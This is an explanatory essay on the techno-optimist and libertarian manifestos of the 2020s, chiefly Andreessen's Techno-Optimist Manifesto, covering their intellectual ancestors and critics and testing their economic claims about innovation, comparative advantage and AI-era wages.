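# Libertarian and techno-optimist manifestos of the 2020s and their influence on tech-sector politics

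## What are these manifestos, and where did they come from?

Since 2020, a small group of American technology investors, founders and executives has published manifestos with broadly the same message, that new technology and free markets make human life better and that regulation, caution and expert control hold both back. The best known is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (the Manifesto), published on 16 October 2023 on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (often called a16z). Andreessen had helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the browser company Netscape before starting the firm with Ben Horowitz in 2009.

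Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm. It raises money from wealthy people and institutions, buys stakes in young companies, and profits if those companies later go public or are bought by larger ones. Most startups never get that far, so a few very large successes have to pay for the failures. In the legal notice under Andreessen's *It's Time to Build* (2020), the firm warns that investors could lose everything they put in. The partners choose the investments and look after the companies the firm partly owns. In Andreessen and Krishnan's interview *Marc Andreessen on Productivity, Scheduling, Reading Habits, Work, and More* (2020), Andreessen said his workload was so intense that it had forced him to live in a far more structured way, yet he also wrote a 5,000-word essay.

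Investors write these manifestos partly to attract founders. Good founders can choose whose money to take, and an essay shows them what sort of investor they would be getting. Public opinion matters too. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with the founder of one of these movements, argues that societies tend to work toward the stories they tell about themselves, and that inspiring science fiction came before the space age for a reason. The order of events is weak evidence for his claim, but the claim does explain why an investor would bother with stories. Investors also have a stake in legislation, because what legislators allow affects the value of cryptocurrency and AI companies. They may believe what they write, but their arguments also favor their investments, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the arguments or the investments came first.

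The firm also reuses its essays. About six months after *It's Time to Build* appeared, Andreessen and Conde (2020) turned it into a call to action for healthcare in *Bio Eats World*. On 1 January 2026, the firm re-released a 2023 conversation, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

A manifesto is a public declaration of what a group believes, what it opposes and what it wants other people to do. Andreessen's has all three. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and judged the text to be less a political programme than a creed. A section headed "The Enemy" follows the beliefs, and an invitation to join follows that. Andreessen also adapts a passage from the *Manifesto of Futurism* (1909) by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, replacing "poetry" with "technology".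 Instead of footnotes, he lists more than fifty "patron saints" to read.

An essay in the art journal e-flux (2025) observes that an earlier crop of manifestos, written to escape the obscure language of academic theory, could leave a lot to the reader because they were brief and aggressive. The same is true of the Manifesto, since anyone who wants the evidence behind a line must find it themselves. Andreessen also insists that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed the next day. Meyer is more convincing, because a writer who lists statism, socialism and central planning among the enemies has taken a political side.

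Six other texts belong beside the Manifesto, though some are manifestos only in a loose sense. Andreessen wrote two alone and one with Horowitz. Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur and former partner at the firm, wrote *The Network State*. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that calls for the fastest possible growth of technology, especially AI. According to the podcast Bankless, "Beff Jezos" is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who also founded the AI startup Extropic. Alexander Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, wrote *The Technological Republic* with a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska.

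| Date | Text | Author and occupation | Investor? | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | *It's Time to Build* | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Yes | The West failed in the pandemic because it had lost the will to build. |
| July 2022 | *The Network State* | Balaji Srinivasan, entrepreneur and investor | Yes | An online community can acquire land and seek diplomatic recognition. |
| July 2022 | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos"), physicist and founder; bayeslord, a pseudonymous writer | No (Verdon); unclear (bayeslord) | Physics favours growing intelligence, and people should help it along. |
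| June 2023 | "Why AI Will Save the World" | Marc Andreessen | Yes | AI will improve most of what people care about, and the fear of it is a moral panic. |
| October 2023 | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Marc Andreessen | Yes | Technology is the only lasting source of growth, and markets are the best way to organise it. |
| July 2024 | "The Little Tech Agenda" | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | Yes | Bad government policy threatens startups, and the firm will back politicians who help them. |
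| February 2025 (book); April 2026 (22-point summary) | *The Technological Republic* | Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir executives | No | Software companies owe their country help with its defence. |

Investors wrote five of the seven manifestos. Andreessen contributed to four, so accounts of a tech-sector ideology rely heavily on his writing.

### Libertarians, optimists and accelerationists

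Libertarianism is the political view that individual liberty and property come first and that the state should do little beyond protecting them. Techno-optimism is the view that new technology is, on the whole, the main source of human improvement. Many people in Silicon Valley hold both views, but neither requires the other. Someone can think that vaccines and reactors are among the best things humans have made and want the government to build them. "Libertarian" therefore describes some of these texts much better than others. Karp and Zamiska, for example, want the software industry to work closely with the state, which a strict libertarian would find alarming.

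Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological and market development. Earlier accelerationists, on both the left and the right, hoped this would transform society. In the Manifesto, Andreessen wants acceleration for a more modest purpose, to keep the existing spiral of growth going.

### The ancestors

Andreessen's list of saints is a fair guide to where the ideas came from. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in 1945 that no planner could collect the knowledge an economy runs on, such as who needs what and what is scarce where, because it is scattered among millions of people. Prices, he argued, pass that knowledge along. Andreessen adopts this argument almost unchanged. As Farrell points out, Hayek is an odd saint for technologists because he fiercely attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", the ambition of the French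 thinker Saint-Simon and his followers to organise society as engineers would.

Andreessen's list includes John Galt, the hero of *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) by the Russian-born novelist Ayn Rand, but not Rand herself. In the novel, Galt is an inventor who leads the most productive people in America on strike against a society that taxes and regulates them.

The first text that closely resembles the recent manifestos dates from August 1994. *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) divided history into three waves, based on farming, factories and knowledge. It argued that bureaucracy belonged to the factory age, so a government suited to the knowledge age would be smaller, perhaps by half or more. It quoted Rand on property rights, called for private ownership of cyberspace, and complained that the tax code favoured heavy industry over fast-moving "baby businesses".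 But it also saw a role for the state. It wanted antitrust law to replace price regulation in telecommunications, and it expected the transition to need more government activity than any period since the New Deal. Andreessen included George Gilder, one of the four authors, in his list of saints 29 years later.

John Perry Barlow went further in February 1996. He had written lyrics for the Grateful Dead and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. His "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", a response to a US law against indecent material online, told the world's governments that they had no authority in cyberspace.

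By then the movement already had its classic critique. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) begins in May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippie protesters in Berkeley. It asks how the heirs of the hippies and the heirs of Reagan came to share a creed less than thirty years later. The two British media scholars answered that both had come to believe that technology brings freedom by itself. People who believed this didn't have to choose between the free public forum that the counterculture wanted online and the free market that the right wanted there, because they expected technology to bring both. The creed also suited its followers, a "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and designers who had good pay and a lot of autonomy but only fixed-term contracts. It promised each of them the chance to become an entrepreneur.

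Barbrook and Cameron objected mainly on historical grounds. The US government paid for most of the internet's first twenty years, IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one, and unpaid hobbyists invented the personal computer. They traced the pattern back to a British government grant of £17,470 for the Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator. That example is weak because Charles Babbage never finished the machine. But the federal funding of the internet is well documented, and it is evidence against crediting private enterprise alone.

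Louis Rossetto, the founder of *Wired* magazine, rudely dismissed the essay as a Marxist reflex (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023, *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*). He argued that new technology reaches the masses only because rich early buyers pay high prices for it first. He may well be right about how inventions spread, but that doesn't settle who paid for inventing them. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, made the better objection that faith in technology had not been typical of the hippies. Later research favours a narrower version of the story. The historian Fred Turner traced one network, the people around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, from the communes of the 1960s to the early online communities and *Wired* (Hepp et al., 2023).

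Andreessen has since embraced the label "Californian ideology". *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) quotes him telling the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that it was "real and correct". Rossetto is also on Andreessen's list of patron saints.

The strangest forerunner of these manifestos is Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. In 1972 the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had wondered whether the revolutionary path might be to push the market's process further instead of withdrawing from it. Land adopted the idea of pushing it further but abandoned the revolutionary aim. He described capitalism as a process that keeps overturning itself until it produces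 machine intelligence, which surpasses human beings and then eliminates them. The word "accelerationism" caught on only in 2010, when the critic Benjamin Noys used it in a book criticizing the idea. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams later proposed a left-wing version that would use capitalist technology, especially automation, to get beyond capitalism.

Land had meanwhile left the university, suffered a breakdown and moved to China, where he began writing about government. In "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), he built on the blog of Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug. Both men reject democracy and equality. They want small states run like companies, each under a chief executive. Residents would have no vote but could move to a competing state.

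The 2020s manifestos draw on Nick Land to different degrees. Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine", meaning the self-reinforcing loop of markets and technology. But where Land expects this machine to make humans obsolete, Andreessen argues that it serves us and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Andreessen also praises liberal democracies and wants them strong, so his citing Land is weak evidence that he shares Land's politics. The e/acc writers Jezos and bayeslord are closer to Land. They credit him with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they profess no special loyalty to biological life.

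### From the pandemic to the pause letter

Andreessen posted *It's Time to Build* on 18 April 2020, while New York City was appealing for rain ponchos to use as medical gowns. He argued that no single party or government could be the cause of the shortages, because every Western country had failed to prepare. He also pointed out that masks, cotton swabs and a system for sending people money needed no breakthroughs. He saw the same failure in housing, universities, factories and transport, and blamed it on inertia, a lack of desire, a failure of will, and regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep newcomers out. He ruled out a shortage of money because Washington had just passed a $2 trillion rescue package in two weeks, capitalism because all these fields are lucrative, and incompetence because people had already built skyscrapers and hospitals.

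"It's Time to Build" gives a hasty explanation of why people don't build. Saying that they don't want to enough comes close to restating the fact that they don't build. Homeowners who block new flats strongly want something other than the flats. Regulatory capture is the only mechanism among the causes Andreessen lists, and he spends two sentences on it. He observes more usefully that things a country builds in huge quantities, such as computers and televisions, get cheaper, while housing, schooling and hospital care get more expensive.

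The essay is also friendly. Andreessen told the right to fight crony capitalism and share buybacks. He invited the left to prove that the public sector could do better, perhaps starting with veterans' hospitals, and asked critics to reply with their own ideas of what to build. The essay does not mention AI. The Manifesto, published three and a half years later, closes with the same words, "It's time to build", but it also lists enemies, including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

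Interest rates rose in 2022 and technology shares fell, with the Nasdaq losing about a third of its value and bitcoin more than 60%. Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter that May, and *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, later welcomed accelerationism as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. The name e/acc plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor, and according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, people outside Silicon Valley first heard of the movement through his rise and fall.

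OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and money and attention moved to AI, giving investors a new boom just after another had ended. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it. Andreessen responded in June 2023 with "Why AI Will Save the World". Four months later, in the Manifesto, he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder.

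## What does the Techno-Optimist Manifesto argue?

The Manifesto has 15 titled parts and runs to 5,221 words, according to the count in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). In "Lies", Andreessen lists what he says people are told about technology, such as that it takes jobs and ruins the environment, and in "Truth" he answers that technology built our civilization. The next six parts contain his economic argument. He then denies being a utopian, describes the sort of person who builds things, and sets out his values and enemies. The last part lists 56 patron saints alphabetically by first name, without linking any of them to a particular claim.

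The writer Virginia Postrel, whom the manifesto lists as a patron saint, says manifestos are "more vigorous than rigorous" and inspire people partly by leaving out details and difficulties. Andreessen chose the form on purpose. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis asked why a busy investor would write one. Andreessen replied that he writes when he reaches a boiling point, and that he had "amped up the feeling" for a particular reader, a 22-year-old deciding whether to start a company. He said the manifesto would be worth it if it reached another dozen Elon Musks.

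### The argument, step by step

Under the refrain of "We believe" there is a real argument. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Everything good depends on economic growth. Societies that stop growing turn to fighting over what they have, and eventually collapse.
2. Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology.
3. Developed countries are losing population, and natural resources have physical and political limits. Technology is therefore the only source that can last.
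4. Free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy, because, as Hayek argued, central planners lack the knowledge to do it.
5. Markets and technology strengthen each other, in the loop of the techno-capital machine.
6. The loop runs on intelligence and energy, so people should increase both without limit.
7. The result is abundance. Prices fall towards zero, and the planet can support many more people.
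8. Whoever slows the loop therefore does harm, because people go without things that would have helped them or kept them alive.

The Techno-Optimist Manifesto makes a stronger claim about growth than its argument needs. Andreessen quotes the economist Paul Collier, who said that growth is not a cure-all but that a lack of it is a "kill-all". To Collier, a society needs growth to do well, but growth doesn't guarantee that it will. Andreessen later declares that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, and vaccines for pandemics. These are good examples, but he chose them from the problems people did solve. Collier's more modest claim would be enough to make growth a priority, and it would leave room to ask which kinds of growth are worth having and who must live with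 the side effects. Andreessen spends little time on either question.

Andreessen then arrives at technology by ruling out the other sources of growth, population and natural resources. He suggests in passing that the world's population may already be shrinking, but it was growing by roughly 70 million a year when he wrote. The error barely affects his argument, since nobody expects population or mining to grow forever on one planet. A bigger problem is his prediction that abundance will lead to "a lot more people", perhaps 50 billion, who will have more ideas and so create more abundance. He has already observed that developed societies, which have the most abundance, are the ones losing people. He may only mean that a rich world could support 50 billion people if they were born. That is easier to believe, but then something other than abundance would have to make the population grow.

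Andreessen adds an argument about motives to Hayek's point about knowledge. The economist David Friedman says that people do things for others out of love, for money or because someone forces them. Love doesn't extend to millions of strangers, and Andreessen thinks the twentieth century's attempts to use force failed, which leaves money. He sees it as an advantage that markets work even when people aren't well-intentioned. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value of what they invent, and concludes that innovation in a market is a kind of philanthropy. These arguments support letting markets make and distribute most things, but they don't show that markets produce all technology. Andreessen doesn't quite believe that they do, since he lists basic research among the things that market wealth should pay for.

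In the manifesto, Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to raise wages by making workers more capable and productive. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he still presents AI more as an aid to human thinking than as a replacement for it. The manifesto also calls for raising everyone's energy consumption to the current level in rich countries, then multiplying it by a thousand, using nuclear fission and later fusion. If both intelligence and energy became almost free, he argues, all physical goods would become as cheap as pencils, which cost little even though they are surprisingly hard to make.

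The Manifesto's conclusion about harm depends on a moral premise that Andreessen leaves out of the text, that withholding a benefit is as bad as inflicting an injury. He supplied it when Pethokoukis asked him to defend his line about AI and murder, borrowing the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the effects of a policy that people see and those they don't. Andreessen said that millions of people die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned indoors because the world hasn't brought them modern energy, and that hardly anyone in a rich country notices. He's right that these deaths should count, but the harms of a technology that nobody has built yet are just as hard to see, so no one can decide from Bastiat's distinction alone whether to speed up or slow down.

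### The techno-capital machine

Andreessen describes the machine as a spiral. A new technology makes something cheaper to produce, so its price falls and buyers have money left to spend on other things. Because human wants never run out, entrepreneurs see a chance to sell something new and put people and machines to work making it. Some of what they invent makes production cheaper still. He also cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that technological advances tend to speed up later ones.

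Nick Land's original version is much darker. His 1994 text *Meltdown* describes a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth and breaks down social order. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains the mechanism with a comparison from engineering. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature about the same, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. Land thinks commerce and industry excite each other in this way. The process has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

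Andreessen gives no argument for his assurance that "all the machines work for us", but his section on markets suggests one. Entrepreneurs make money only by selling people things they want, so buyers direct what the machines do. This is a decent reply to Land as long as humans do the buying and know what they are getting, but it doesn't help people who live next to a factory and buy nothing from it. Near the end, Andreessen concedes that machines take some decisions away from us, but says the freedom that abundance brings more than makes up for it. Vincent Lê, in *The No-Human Future*, thinks that accelerationists who expect technology to lift humanity towards paradise have misunderstood accelerationism, which is fair as a reading of Land.

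If the machine "never ends" and always spirals upward, it is unclear why it needs accelerationists to push it. Andreessen's answer, which is clearer in the interview than in the Manifesto, is that people can obstruct it. He told Pethokoukis that American productivity grew about twice as fast before the late 1960s as it has since, and he blamed a culture that had turned against progress. In his account, microchips and software got a "free pass" because they were too small or too immaterial to scare people the way a dam or an airliner does, but now people fear software too. The enemies therefore serve a purpose in his argument, since without them he would need another explanation for why a machine that is supposed to keep speeding up has been slowing down for fifty years.

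### Values and enemies

Andreessen praises roughly the qualities an investor would want in a founder, including ambition, aggression, persistence, courage, free inquiry and a taste for risk, and he rejects resentment. He accepts wealth and fame as motives but ranks the satisfaction of building something above them. He says technology is open to everyone, whatever their race, religion, sex or politics, and that a contributor needs only "a positive attitude and a cheap laptop". This friendly passage comes soon after a much more warlike one, in which he paraphrases the Futurist Marinetti, calls humans the apex predator and writes that "we are conquerors".

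At the start of "The Enemy", Andreessen claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone on for six decades under various names. These include "sustainability", "existential risk", "risk management" and "de-growth", the proposal that rich economies should shrink. He also lists "ESG", the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors use to judge companies. Other names come from inside the tech industry, such as "trust and safety", internet companies' term for dealing with fraud, harassment and other abuse on their services, and "tech ethics", the study of how people ought to build and use technology. Later he adds broader enemies, including stagnation, statism, socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies, censorship and experts who never suffer the consequences of being wrong.

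The Manifesto groups de-growth, trust and safety, risk management and sustainability together as enemies, but they have different aims. A supporter of de-growth wants less production, while a trust-and-safety team at a payments company wants customers to feel safe enough to keep paying. Meyer pointed out that ideas such as risk management and sustainability needn't stop technological progress and can help a society decide what route it should take. Andreessen has partly agreed elsewhere. He told Pethokoukis that all new technologies bring risks, and that earlier generations were right to harness the good, deal with the bad and keep moving, which is a fair description of risk management. Perhaps he objects to people who use the term as a polite way of saying no, but he doesn't say so in the Manifesto.

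Andreessen argues at more length against the precautionary principle. He told Pethokoukis that the principle forbids a new technology until someone proves it harmless. Nobody could prove that about anything, so a government that applied the rule consistently would approve nothing. The Manifesto says the principle would have prevented almost all progress since people first harnessed fire. He is right about that version of the principle, but many of its defenders hold a weaker one, that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain, and his argument doesn't address it. He also claims that the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians more often trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern.

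Andreessen insists that the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He wants to convert his opponents, so he promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted and invites them in because "the water is warm". But in the same part of the manifesto, he attacks institutions as desperate to justify their funding and experts as "delusional" and playing God. He also diagnoses people who hold the bad ideas with *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a festering envy that distorts a person's values. Telling people that they only disagree because they are bitter is less generous than simply calling their ideas terrible.

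### Tensions within the text

The Manifesto is more political than Andreessen admits, as Meyer objected, but the most charitable reading of Andreessen's denial is that he means "not partisan". He writes that some techno-optimists are left-wing and some right-wing, and that material abundance leaves people free to choose their own religion, politics and way of life. He told Pethokoukis that he had tried to be even-handed, and that a reader could take the Manifesto as the economic policy of Bill Clinton and Al Gore. That is a plausible description of his aims in October 2023. But he also said in the interview that the disagreement was about "the ordering of society", which is a deeply political subject. Farrell makes the opposite complaint, that Andreessen has stripped the politics out, leaving only good people who embrace progress and enemies who don't. The two complaints are compatible, because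 Andreessen takes a side in politics but says little about how people who disagree should settle things.

Andreessen also says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "constrained vision". In *A Conflict of Visions*, Sowell describes people with this vision as seeing human beings as permanently flawed and so looking for workable trade-offs, while others think the right arrangements could improve human nature and solve society's problems for good. Yet Andreessen wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Meyer found the denial of utopianism as implausible as the denial of politics. The conservative writer Yuval Levin was kinder. *For Whom Shall We Build?* (Levin, 2024) calls the worldview "(mostly) resistant to utopian temptations".

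The best defence against the charge that the manifesto's ambitions contradict its "constrained vision" is that the constraint applies to people and methods and does not limit results. When Pethokoukis raised this objection, Andreessen answered with the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "slouching towards utopia". He said that technologists and the things they build are deeply flawed, but that small changes add up. He is right about the arithmetic, since energy use that grew by 2% a year would be a thousand times larger after about 350 years, without a revolution. Other passages are harder to defend. Andreessen writes that the constrained vision "means taking people as they are", but a few lines later he believes in "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" into people who can advance technology. He goes on to mention technical education and practical skills, which is harmless,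 but he put the passage under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen". His promise that technology can solve every material problem is also hard to reconcile with thinking in trade-offs.

Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, because markets create the wealth that pays for it. But he rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals" farmed by the state. These positions are consistent, since he supports helping people who can't support themselves and objects to paying people who can. He thinks work gives people pride and purpose, and he expects there always to be enough of it, so he considers a basic income both harmful and unnecessary. His argument depends largely on this forecast about jobs. If machines did leave large numbers of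 willing people without work, those people would be vulnerable too, and Andreessen doesn't say what he would do for them. Milton Friedman, one of the manifesto's patron saints, was less worried that state payments would make people dependent. He proposed a negative income tax, under which the government would pay cash to anyone whose income fell below a certain level.

Andreessen praises decentralisation, warning that centralisation "will starve you to death", and wants America and its allies to have strong armed forces. Most libertarians would see no contradiction, because Hayek's argument is about whether a planner can know what millions of buyers want, and citizens don't buy defence individually. Andreessen names national defence among the things that markets pay for, and believes that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. His praise for President Nixon's call to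 build 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000 is harder to reconcile with decentralisation, because Washington set that target. He could say that he admires the ambition and would leave the building to private companies.

Companies are centralised too. *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023), a reply on the academic blog Crooked Timber, cites the economists Ronald Coase and Herbert Simon for the observation that large hierarchical organisations structure much of a market economy. Inside such a firm, managers plan and employees mostly do what the plan requires. Andreessen's answer is that a badly run firm loses its customers, whereas a centralised institution without competitors can carry on as it likes. He gives such institutions the motto "We don't care, because we don't have to." By that test, the Pentagon is the kind of institution he warns about, because it has no domestic competitor.

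## Do its claims about markets, wages and growth hold up?

Five of the Manifesto's economic claims are specific enough to check. Andreessen says that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, that comparative advantage guarantees jobs, that technology raises wages, that markets prevent monopolies, and that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. All five have some truth, and their problems come mostly from absolute words like "guarantees" and "prevent".

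### The 2% that innovators keep

The figure comes from a 2004 working paper by William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize. He studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that they initially kept about 7% of the gain from innovation as extra profit. For example, if a firm cut the cost of making a product by a dollar, competition would push the price down by 93 cents, leaving the firm with 7 cents and its customers with the rest. Nordhaus judged that imitators then eroded this profit by about 20% a year, which left innovators with 2.2% of the gain over the long run. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the estimate to major industries and still found that innovators captured a tiny fraction of the benefit.

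Free-market writers liked this number long before Andreessen did. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) calculated that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit, and asked why innovators work for so little. Nordhaus himself suggested that they may be too optimistic about their chances. If so, founders' optimism benefits everyone else, whether or not it benefits the founders.

So Andreessen is right that buyers get most of the gain from a typical innovation. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, estimated that an extra dollar of corporate research returns about four times as much to society as to the firm that spends it. That gap is smaller than the one Nordhaus found, but they measured something different, so their estimate doesn't refute his. Both results imply that firms have too little reason to do research, which is the usual economic argument for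 paying for some of it with taxes.

Andreessen overreaches when he concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". Nordhaus inferred the value of innovation from productivity statistics, which count what firms sell but leave out harm to others, such as air pollution. Nordhaus knew this well and later helped to measure that harm. According to the American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of a 2011 study, he, Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated the cost of air pollution from each American industry. Coal-fired power stations did damage worth between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value they added to the economy. The damage also exceeded the value added in oil-fired power, waste burning, sewage treatment, stone quarrying and marinas. The summary warns against closing these industries, but says that they pollute more than they would if they had to pay for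 the damage, and that making them pay would raise their prices and reduce their output.

A product can also hurt non-users in less visible ways. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students and real money. In an earlier version, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, so by the standard measure they valued it highly. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram the two sums were $47 and $10. Many students apparently used the apps because being the only one missing was worse. The result shows that people can pay for a product, use it every day and still wish it didn't exist, though it is weak evidence about products like vaccines or refrigerators, because it comes from American students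 answering questions about two apps.

A defender can reply that the harms are small next to the gains, and the figures for air pollution support this. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus found that it caused about $185 billion of damage a year in total, less than 2% of American output at the time. The gains from innovation as a whole could easily have been larger than that. But a regulator has to judge whether a particular new product does more good than harm, and the overall balance doesn't show that.

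### Does comparative advantage guarantee a job?

Andreessen writes that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The economist David Ricardo used the idea to explain why two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Each should specialise in whatever it gives up least to produce. The same reasoning applies to people and machines. Suppose that an AI and a human can each write reports or carry out repairs, at these rates:

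| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 report |
| Human | 1 | 4 | a quarter of a report |

The AI is 100 times better at reports but only 25 times better at repairs, so the human should do repairs. If the human moves an hour from reports to repairs, they write one fewer report and do four more repairs. The AI can then skip four repairs, which frees 4% of an hour, and write four reports in that time. Together they do the same number of repairs and write three more reports, even though the human is worse at both jobs.

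Ricardo's principle guarantees gains from trade, but not a living wage. An employer who needs four repairs can hire the human for an hour or rent the AI for 4% of an hour, so the human's hourly wage can't exceed 4% of the price of an AI-hour. If an AI-hour costs $500, the ceiling is $20. If it costs $1, the ceiling is four cents. The human has the same comparative advantage and the same useful work to do in both cases, but nobody can live on four cents an hour.

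Several recent economic models contain a version of this ceiling on wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that once AI can do all valuable work, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the price of AI sets the pay of replaceable workers during the transition. The results in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) are more hopeful. A worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine, but a person who is good at coordinating others can earn more, even when the AI far exceeds humans in every field of knowledge. In the path the paper plots, however, coordinators' wages also fall as AI improves.

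The best defence of Andreessen's view is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion. He imagines a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because Marc's time is worth more spent on deals. Computing power is also limited, so people will compete to use it for whatever is most valuable. If an hour of computing can earn $2,000 in engineering, it makes no sense to spend it on a medical appointment worth $1,000 when a human doctor is available. A richer society would also bid more for the AI's best uses, so the price of an AI-hour could stay high even if chips became very cheap to make.

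Restrepo's model allows for a similar result. As Fortune (2026) explains it, society might use its computing power for the work that growth depends on, such as mastering fusion, and leave much ordinary work to people because it isn't important enough to automate. Labour's share of national income would still shrink towards zero in this model, because the rest of the economy would grow so much faster.

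Noah Smith claims only that good jobs for everyone are possible. He worries that AI and people compete for energy and land, as cars and horses competed for space in cities. Cars displaced horses even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things. In his 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith says readers can read it as an argument for some legal limit on data centres. The strongest defence of Andreessen's guarantee may therefore need the kind of rule that Andreessen opposes.

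Barnett (2025) is gloomier in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts from a common formula for output, Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, more labour means lower wages if nothing else changes. If a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten, wages fall by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they return to where they were. But if land matters too and b is only 0.3, wages still end up about 21% lower, unless better technology makes up the difference.

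Barnett expects technological progress to keep wages up for years, then to stop doing so as inventions get harder to find. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds cover only wages, and people could also live on dividends or government payments. His logical point doesn't depend on these guesses. Comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food.

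Employers might not give people the tasks at which they have the advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers jobs made of sequential steps, where somebody has to check the AI's work each time it hands over to a human. Letting the AI do every step, including one that a person would do better, can cost the employer less than giving that step to the person and checking the AI's work twice. In the example, the human might lose the repairs to the AI because they come between two reports.

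Ricardo, one of the Manifesto's patron saints, at first believed that machinery benefited every class. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying that he had been wrong and that workers who feared machines could be right, so he evidently didn't think his theory guaranteed them any benefit.

### Do wages follow technology?

Andreessen argues that technology raises wages because it raises productivity, and markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to output. He says 300 years of history prove this.

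Andreessen is right about wages over the full 300 years, since they are far higher now than in 1723. Standard growth theory also supports his defenders. Adding more machines of the same kind brings smaller and smaller gains, so long-run growth has to come from better technology. *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please!, argues that better technology then raises productivity, which raises incomes. Pay has also risen in recent decades, though less dramatically. The median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, according to figures that Noahpinion cites to counter fears of automation.

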